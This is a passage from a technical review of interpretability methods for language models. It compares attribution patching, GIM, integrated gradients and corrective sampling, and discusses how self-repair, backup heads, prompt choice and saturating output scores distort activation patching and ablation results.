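The weighted average is 1, so the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for each of the first two positions and 0 × (0 − 1) = 0 for the third. In general, raising a position's score changes the head's output only if the value at that position differs from the current weighted average.

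The gradient with respect to the values is not zero, since a small increase in the first value raises the output by half as much. Components that wrote the information at the first two positions therefore keep their credit, while those that made the head attend to these positions lose it. The components that lose credit must come before the head, and their role is similar to that of the early parts of the indirect object circuit.

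Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as AtP\* does, still gives an effect of zero, because one weight falls by 0.5, the other rises by 0.5, and both values are 1. Activation patching a single score gives the same result. Attribution patching is therefore correct by its own standard, which is to estimate the effect of changing one thing at a time. Edin and colleagues reject that standard for cases like this. They borrow Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Both are responsible for his death, even though either bullet alone would have killed him.

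Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly and makes exact cancellation less likely.
- It treats the scale in each normalization as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, so that they share the credit.

The temperature change has no effect if the third weight is exactly zero. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the gradient on the first score is about 0.01, and a temperature of 2 at least doubles it.

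To see whether such redundancy occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores in many heads, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2-1B and other models, removing both often had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They acknowledge that they can't show that GIM's improvement comes from handling redundancy, since a higher temperature also changes the gradient in other ways. In one of the seven models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the results worse.

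### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. They start from a standard expansion of the true effect:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as the activation changes. The first term therefore measures how much the model's response curves along the patch. For example, suppose a component's activation is a single number a, the score is 3a + a², and the patch moves a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 3, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6, while the true effect is 10. The Hessian is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the difference between the true effect and the estimate.

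Calculating the term for a real model takes one further backward pass and never requires writing out the whole Hessian. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The same term provides a warning that needs no exact intervention:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

In the example, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate.

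Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, not the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction. The error therefore depends on how the later layers respond, so we might expect larger errors for components with more layers after them.

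Their main measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects, averages the size of the errors on them, and divides by the range of true effects. They compared the correction with GIM and with integrated gradients, which replaces the single gradient with an average over points along the patch:

integrated gradients = change in activation · average gradient along the way

When only one component moves, this approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. However, it needs a separate calculation for each head, which would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task in Llama-3.1-8B. EAP-IG, the faster version that many circuit studies use, moves all components at once, so it measures something different.

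| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
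| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run | 89.5% |

For the heads that matter most, attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across the 14 combinations of model and task, and it was highest on factual recall. For a typical head the error was 4–7%, compared with about 35% for neurons patched before their activation function and 42–45% for the whole residual stream. This agrees with Nanda's expectation about small and large changes.

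The correction works well on the indirect object task in most models and much less well on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step overshot and more than doubled the error. The error of integrated gradients there also rose from 17.3% with ten points to 18.5% with 35, although more points should bring it closer to the exact effect. Some of the measured error in that setting therefore probably comes from something other than the curvature of the model's response.

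The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which researchers would rarely care about.

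### The case of head L4H11

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4. Over 50 prompts, activation patching measured an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, and ranked the head 27th. A shortlist of 26 heads, the number in the published circuit, would have just missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

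Zhang and Wang describe L4H11 as a Duplicate Token Head. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, the Duplicate Token Heads are in layers 0 and 3, and the only kind of head in layer 4 is a Previous Token Head. If L4H11 is that head, attribution patching nearly missed one of the two components that start the longest chain in the circuit, four steps back from the output. The head changes what later heads attend to, and flat attention gradients hide this kind of influence.

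Zhang and Wang chose this single head to illustrate a failure. On the same task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. They say it tends to underestimate heads with large activations, for which the patch makes a large change, and they do not give depth as the cause of the error. The example shows that attribution patching can leave an early head off a shortlist, but it is weak evidence of how many it leaves off.

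### Whether GIM is an improvement

Edin and colleagues found GIM more faithful than the other gradient methods in most of their comparisons, but Zhang and Wang found that it did worse than plain attribution patching on every task but one of 13, greater-than in GPT-2 small. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the five most important heads and GIM found 24%.

Edin and colleagues measured success by removing components cumulatively. Removing the highest-ranked ones should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and removing the lowest-ranked ones should change it little (sufficiency). Zhang and Wang instead compared each head's score with the effect of patching that head alone. If two components can stand in for each other, removing both reveals their effect, but patching either alone does not. GIM is designed to give such components credit, so it should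 do better on Edin and colleagues' measures and worse on Zhang and Wang's.

That probably explains only part of the disagreement, because the result also changes within the second study. In a comparison on Pythia-410M that covered all attention heads rather than just the top five, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM seems to improve many small estimates while distorting some of the largest. Zhang and Wang say their result does not count against GIM for its intended use.

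Plain attribution patching with the second-order correction is the better choice for making a shortlist to check with activation patching one head at a time. There is more reason to use GIM if the concern is redundant early components, but patching single heads would then be the wrong check because it would reject many of the components GIM was designed to find.

### Errors at different depths

The studies offer several measurements that bear on depth, and they do not agree.

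| Model and components | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, components within each layer | Faithfulness of the ranking | GIM clearly ahead in early layers, integrated gradients slightly ahead in middle and late ones |
| GPT-2 small, heads | How fast the curvature changes during a patch | Highest in layer 0, falling steadily to layer 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, heads | The same | No clear trend |
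| Pythia-410M, heads, indirect object | Reliability score | Highest in layers 11–15 of 24 (relative depth 0.48–0.65) |
| Pythia-410M, neurons | Typical error | 41% in the last layer, 35% over all layers |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream features | Average size of error | About 14 times larger at layer 9 than at layer 5 |

GIM's lead in early layers fits the idea that ordinary gradients are less accurate for early components. Edin and colleagues report similar patterns in other models and datasets. But they ranked and removed components one layer at a time. A method could rank the components of layer 2 badly without rating layer 2 as a whole too low, so this experiment can't show whether gradients favour late layers over early ones. All the methods also scored worse in the top layers, and Edin and colleagues were unsure whether the methods were less faithful there or the scale of the measure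 had changed.

The results for GPT-2 small give the clearest support for a depth effect. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature changed several hundred times faster in the first layer than in the last. Their correction mattered most for early and middle heads and was nearly unnecessary in the last few layers. They attribute this pattern to the shorter path from late layers to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a flat profile with occasional spikes, which they suggest may be due to its different attention and MLP design. Current models resemble Gemma 2 more than GPT-2, so GPT-2's pattern may not carry over to them.

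In Pythia-410M, the predicted error was concentrated in the middle layers. Zhang and Wang locate this model's indirect object circuit in layers 11–15, so the location of the error may reflect the task more than the method. The prediction also relies on the second-order term, which overshot badly only in this setting.

The last two rows go against the idea that errors shrink toward the output. Neurons in Pythia-410M's last layer had a typical error of 41%, no better than the 35% for neurons in general (the uncertainty ranges overlap). Estimates for last-layer neurons still have to pass through the neuron's own activation function and the final softmax, which are both nonlinear. The last row covers features, which are directions that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the residual stream. Errors on features were much larger at layer 9 than at layer 5, but many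 more features had large effects at layer 9, and the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true effects at both layers.

Most of these figures give the size of the error but not its direction. A late-layer bias requires attribution patching to underestimate early components relative to late ones. Large errors in early layers would make a ranking less reliable, but they would not produce this bias if overestimates were as common as underestimates. L4H11 is the only early component here with published figures for both the estimated and the true effect. The evidence supports the claim that attribution patching can miss early heads in GPT-2 small, but there is little evidence of a general late-layer bias in larger models.

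### Correcting the estimates with a few exact runs

A more recent method corrects the estimates by sampling their errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. If so, a small sample can reveal an error that the rest share. Their procedure for the neurons of one layer is:

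1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to every estimate not yet checked.
4. Spend the rest of the budget, 256 exact measurements in all, on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

This gave a lower average error than spending the same time only on step 4. The error was 17–26% lower in Gemma 2 9B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons. It was 11–24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower in Qwen3-32B.

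The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the indirect object task in Gemma 2 9B. Both approaches already found almost all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain came mainly from better estimates of the many small effects. This gain matters less for making a shortlist of important neurons than for adding up effects by layer, where a small error shared by thousands of neurons could shift the total.

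The main results pool three MLP layers in each model, so they don't show whether the errors vary with depth. The method could show this, though, because it keeps the sign of each error and fits a separate correction for each layer. If the corrections consistently raised the importance of early layers relative to late ones, that would be direct evidence of a late-layer bias. A few dozen neurons per layer would be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that samples of 32 or 64 captured most of the gain.

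In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and their errors recurred from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a second version of the method, in which they measured some heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average estimate on new ones. This cut the error by 75–79% for factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

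They attribute that failure to the choice of heads to measure. On each calibration prompt, the procedure measures the heads with the largest estimates first, so the errors it finds for a head can differ from that head's usual error. In the factual recall test, it measured only 13–18% of the heads and left the other estimates unchanged. A head like L4H11, which has a large effect but a small estimate, could easily go unmeasured and keep that estimate.

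## What ablation shows when later layers compensate

Researchers check attribution patching against exact interventions, but even an exact total effect can understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss when a component is ablated. In the invented model, component B compensated for most of the damage from removing L. Whether ablation favours any part of a network depends on how much of this self-repair occurs in real models, and at which depths.

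### The Chinchilla experiment

McGrath and colleagues ran the original experiment on a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that name a subject and a relation but stop before the answer, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they measured each attention and MLP block's effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, using direct logit attribution for the direct effect and resample ablation for the total effect. Resampling once gave noisy results, so they averaged over 15 resamples.

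The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. This was unexpected, because ablation removes a block's own contribution and may also break later blocks that depend on it, which should make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

To find out why the damage was so small, they recalculated the direct effects of all later blocks after each ablation:

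compensation = sum over later blocks of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

In one example, ablating the attention block of layer 18 caused the attention block of layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. The other attention blocks hardly changed, but many later MLPs did. In the intact model, these MLPs lowered the score of the top token, which the researchers call erasure. After the ablation they lowered it less, so later layers can compensate by subtracting less as well as by contributing more.

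| Ablated layer | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost none | Large |
| Middle to about three quarters of the way through | Larger than the total effect | Small, because compensation restores about 70% of the loss |
| Very late | Accounts for nearly all of the total effect | Close to the direct effect, because few layers remain to respond |

Compensation tracked damage most closely at layer 23, where a straight-line fit on an attention block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. The fitted lines implied incomplete compensation at every layer after the 13th. Attention produced most of the response to ablations at earlier layers, but at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less.

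Ablation does not inherently favour late layers. It gives early blocks large scores that a direct readout misses, and self-repair hides the effects of middle blocks the most. The middle here extends slightly into the last third of the model, since layer 23 has a relative depth of about 0.7. The very last layers do have an advantage over the middle ones, because little comes after them to compensate.

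The large early effects are weaker evidence about where the model recalls facts, because replacing an early block's output with its value on another prompt can disrupt everything after it, including computation unrelated to baseball. The researchers also ablated only the last token position, which left the model's processing of the name "Honus Wagner" intact.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN(2.5), skipping or altering a layer sometimes caused performance to drop sharply at first but mostly recover by the output. Performance typically did not recover after changes to early layers.

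### Why later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues, who first saw self-repair in the indirect object circuit, suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards redundancy. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still self-repairs, so there must be at least one other cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would also reward redundancy, but they did not test this.

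Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for causes by ablating individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair for one head and one token as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

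Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. In Pythia-1B this included heads in the last layer, which was surprising because Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks of each layer side by side, so there was no block left to respond. The repair had to come from the final normalization, which usually divides by a smaller number after an ablation and so enlarges every surviving contribution. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then:

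change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because the percentages were so erratic that they had to limit each to between 0 and 100.

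They also traced the weakening of erasure to single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. When the researchers ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt.

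A more speculative explanation is that many layers do the same kind of work. Each layer may refine a draft answer in the residual stream. If so, a later head will do a task that an earlier one has left undone. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in the indirect object circuit. The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on the original task if they receive the residual stream that the main Name Movers normally read.

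Rushing and Nanda offer evidence against this explanation, which they call anecdotal: Previous Token Heads and induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair. In the indirect object circuit, these heads come well before the Name Movers. If earlier heads are generally less subject to self-repair, ablation will understate the effect of the late heads that write an answer more than that of the earlier heads that prepare it, which is the opposite of a late-layer bias.

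### Why ablation still finds important components

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. Researchers only have to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If an important head has an effect of 1 and a typical head has an effect of 0.01, repairing 70% of the damage reduces the important head's measured effect to 0.3, which is still 30 times that of the typical head.

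The argument is convincing for the largest components but not for borderline ones, because the amount of repair varies greatly between heads and also varies between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeds the original effect, so ablating a useful head improves the prediction. When the repair is complete, ablation doesn't show that the component matters.

Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects. A head that contributes nothing directly to the answer has no direct effect to repair, even if later components replace the information it supplied to other heads. Their finding that self-repair is common in later layers therefore does not show that it is rare for early components.

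Repair may also matter less in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task, and split the outcome of an ablation into exact parts:

harm at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalization

"Suppression released" means that heads like the Negative Name Movers lower the predicted name's score less once the retrieval heads are removed. When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

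They then compared six Pythia models after removing the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, a loss of about 0.38 logits remained. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release, 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest. Other attention heads also responded less as model size increased.

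This suggests that results from GPT-2 small may overstate the problem for larger models. But the comparison covers only one task and one type of head, and the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model still made up for about 70% of the loss on factual recall.

### Redundant components and single ablations

Ablation can also miss a component when nothing later in the network changes its behaviour, as with the inputs to an OR gate. Conmy and colleagues built such a gate in a small model:

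output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. With x and y both at 1, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Removing either input alone gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1, and removing both gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. ACDC kept only one of the two inputs. A gradient-based method tested alongside it found neither, because the gradient of ReLU at −1 is zero.

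Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show how to find both inputs by patching in both directions. Since noising can miss part of an OR gate and denoising part of an AND gate, they run both searches and classify each connection by where it appears:

- Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates.
- Connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates.
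- Connections that both find belong to what they call ADDER gates, where each input adds its own share.

The two searches need comparable cut-offs, or some ADDER connections will end up in the wrong group. In language models, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss some of these backup paths, wherever they are in the network.

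Adding up the effects of single ablations can also overstate how much a group of layers matters. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which are not adjacent, the joint effect of 16.49 almost matched the sum of the separate effects, 16.32. Neighbouring layers probably depend on one another's output, so adding their separate effects counts some of the same damage more than once. This makes the sum of single-layer effects a poor way to estimate how much of a computation happens in each third of a network.

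### Dormant backups

A backup component is harder to find than an input to an OR gate, because it may do almost nothing in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) studied the best-known case, the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The logit difference on their prompts averaged 2.57. Removing the three main Name Mover Heads lowered it by only 0.28, because the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

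Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed from the intact model cannot always identify a backup. Suppose the invented model has a fourth component, N, that never writes anything. Component B also writes nothing while L is working, so B and N have the same output, and removing either has no effect. If both would write in the same direction, their gradients are also the same. Any method that scores components one at a time from this information must give B and N the same score, although B can replace three quarters of L's contribution and N can replace none of it. Denoising does not help either, because B's clean value is zero and restoring it changes nothing.

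The solution is to remove the main component first. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. For a set S of main components and a candidate u, the score is:

CoAx score = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u while S is in place

The logit difference gives B a score of 3 − 0 = 3 and N a score of 0 − 0 = 0. A component that matters equally in both situations also scores 0, so the method identifies components that become more important. The actual measure of effect is the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gave the tokens, so it does not require knowing the right answer.

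With the three Name Movers as S, CoAx ranked the other 141 heads. The researchers scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 by chance. CoAx scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model, a version of AtP\*, scored 0.665. Most of this gap came from removing S first. AtP\* scored 0.938 when the researchers applied it before and after the removal and ranked heads by the change.

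A control experiment makes it unlikely that CoAx merely finds heads that react to any disturbance. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the Name Movers, the average score was 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

They also tested whether the heads that CoAx found do the repair. After removing the Name Movers, they froze the top eight CoAx heads at their original outputs so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the last figure varied widely. CoAx therefore seems to find heads that do the repair, including some that are not among the known backups.

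Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests in which they removed one of four kinds of head and compared CoAx scores with the repair by each remaining head. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. It was positive for two kinds found in the early and middle layers of the indirect object circuit, induction heads and duplicate token heads. This hints that some repair follows early ablations but does not show how much.

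CoAx also needs the main components as input. A researcher who gets them from a direct readout will usually start with late heads, and the backups for those heads must be at least as late. Adding the backups makes the circuit more accurate but can also make it look more concentrated near the output, as it does in the indirect object circuit.

### A search that found no backup circuit

Some behaviours may have no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". In each model they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The circuits made up 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and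 7–13% in the other models.

They then deleted the whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for another. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement still recovered no more than 6%.

This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that works in parallel with the first. Punzo and colleagues note that it does not rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different search would find. The test may also miss a dormant backup that becomes active only when the main circuit is silent. It appears to leave the deleted connections with their values from the other sentence, so the main circuit still promotes the wrong kind of noun.

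Another possible explanation is the layout of the circuit. The first MLP layer was among the most important components in all four models, although it contributed little directly to the output. If later layers depend on it for information about the verb, removing its connections leaves them without the information they need to compensate. This fits the Chinchilla result that early ablations have large effects.

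### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose an earlier signal all the time, and that ablation only reveals this by removing the signal. In their view, an ablation is one point on a scale, and researchers have mistaken a steady relationship for a reaction to damage because they looked at only one point.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and the researchers call these the core. Let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose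 of:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. For the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far toward "false" as the false statement does, rather than just removing the signal. If the activations were 6 and −6, the same ablation would give a dose of 0. With zero, mean and resample ablation, therefore, the experimenter does not choose the dose, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

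Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network respond to different doses. They looked at single neurons and similarly small parts of attention heads and MLPs, which they call directions. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that a direction's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and the direction is a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes the signal on. In the intact Gemma 2 9B, one counterweight in layer 38 lowered support for the right verdict on true statements by 1.42 logits. At a dose of −1, it raised that support by 0.47 logits.

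Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual instead of switching on at some threshold, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line, since a slightly curved line predicted the points at 0.5 and −0.5 considerably better.

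The study covers only the verdict task in these four models, with the answer read at a single token. As a check on a different task, the method was also applied to the indirect object circuit. Seven of the ten heads after the core followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One head that suppresses the predicted name had a slope seven times steeper than any other.

"Standing opposition" describes that head well, but it fits the backup heads less well. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together supported the correct name even in the intact model. For heads like these, a negative slope means only that their contribution grows as the Name Movers' signal weakens, which most people would call a response. The dose account is more convincing as an argument against the idea that a backup is completely inactive until something breaks.

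### The disagreement over normalization

Ahmad and colleagues also found a much smaller role for normalization than Rushing and Nanda had. In the three neurons they checked closely, it could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution.

| Study | Intervention | Share due to normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling single heads | About 30% of a head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Removing three Name Movers | About 20% of the backups' growth in importance |
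| Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues | Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL | About 14% of the repair |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping a core neuron's value | At most 4.5% of the change in contribution |

The percentages are shares of different quantities, so they are only roughly comparable. Much of the gap is probably also due to the different interventions: deleting a component tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while swapping in a value from the opposite statement need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization has a real effect when researchers delete components, and say that their own check does not carry over to such experiments. Anyone who uses ordinary ablation should therefore control for this effect, for example by holding the normalization scale fixed.

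### Whether compensation happens only in late layers

Ahmad and colleagues suggest why every compensating component found so far has been in a late layer. Earlier studies of self-repair identified these components by direct logit attribution, which is less reliable for layers further from the output. This method would miss a component that compensates by changing what later heads read instead of writing to the output. If this is right, the apparent concentration of self-repair in late layers is an example of late-layer bias.

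The explanation is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. They chose their directions by projecting each one through the unembedding and looking for words such as "true" and "false", a method that favours the same late layers. All 68 directions they selected have a relative depth of about 0.6 or more. The core neurons are also in the second half of each network, and only components after the core can compensate for it. A proper test would start from an important component in the first third of a network and measure how all later components respond, without using the unembedding to choose which components to examine.

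## Mechanisms missed because of the prompts, the output score or the parts chosen

Ahmad and colleagues could not have found compensation in early layers, because the way they chose directions to study favoured late layers. Every experiment involves similar choices, including which prompts to use, how to score the output and how to divide the network into parts. Each choice can hide a mechanism, even if every later measurement is exact.

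### What both prompts share

Activation patching misses any component that does the same thing on the clean and the corrupted prompt, even when the behaviour depends on that component.

Suppose a model completes "Renault is headquartered in" with "France" and "Ferrari is headquartered in" with "Italy". The word "headquartered" reaches the model in several pieces. An early component, J, joins them and writes r = 1 to signal that the sentence asks for a place. Another component writes s = 1 for Renault and s = −1 for Ferrari, and a later one combines the two signals:

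logit of "France" − logit of "Italy" = 4 × r × s

The difference is 4 for Renault and −4 for Ferrari. Since r is 1 in both runs, patching J from one run into the other changes nothing, and J scores 0. But setting r to 0 would remove the model's preference entirely. Patching between prompts with the same company and different verbs would reveal J.

This kind of omission probably affects early layers most, because they perform steps that later computation depends on, such as joining word pieces and setting the context. But it can also hide late components, such as a head that promotes all country names equally.

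Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of words to corrupt can hide both early and late heads in a circuit. On the indirect object task, they patched each attention head and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three late Name Mover Heads and neither of the two early Duplicate Token Heads they were looking for. The Duplicate Token Heads may not have stood out because the original and corrupted prompts both contain a repeated name. When they changed the first "John" and the "Mary" instead, they detected all three Name Movers with nearly every version of the method. They recommend corrupting different words in turn, since each choice traces different information through the model.

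### Prompts that leave a mechanism inactive

Patching in either direction cannot detect a mechanism that none of the test prompts trigger. For example, a head that responds only to sentences with four names will score zero in a study that uses sentences with two, whichever layer the head is in. Attention heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset. This is part of the background to HeadVis, a tool for visualising heads that Anthropic researchers describe on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

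Even a small change in a prompt's wording can change where in a model a behaviour appears to be located. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, studied gender bias in models that answer questions about photographs. These models process the image in vision layers, then pass the output to language layers. The researchers asked questions such as whether a photo showed a woman with a certain occupation, then blended one layer's activations with those from a question about the opposite gender.

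In InstructBLIP-7B, when the question mentioned gender and occupation, the intervention changed the score by 0.27 in the last language layer and 0.03 in the last vision layer. When the question mentioned only skin and hair, the change was about 0.27 in the vision layers, more than in any language layer tested. Changing the question therefore moved the most sensitive part of the network from the end to the beginning.

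Different prompts can also produce circuits that look different but perform the same function. Makou and colleagues found this on their copying task, where rarer tokens gave systematically larger circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. The tests detected the two mechanisms in the six models where ablation had confirmed that the mechanisms used different components.

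Researchers can test one circuit on the prompts used to find another before concluding that the two reflect different mechanisms. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits for the indirect object task fall into families. A circuit averaged over all prompts would obscure the differences between these families.

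### Scores that saturate

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so large effects of different sizes can look the same. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". Altering one layer lowers the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 8, and altering another lowers it by 12. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.5 to 0.0003 in the first case and 0.000006 in the second. Both drops in probability round to 0.500.

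Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of output score can hide differences between layers. When they scored the model by its probability of answering "yes", the effect was 0.3700 at every layer they tested, because the intervention pushed the probability close to zero each time. When they used the logit difference, the effect varied by layer. It was largest at language layer 8, at 3.00, and was about 2.51 throughout the vision layers.

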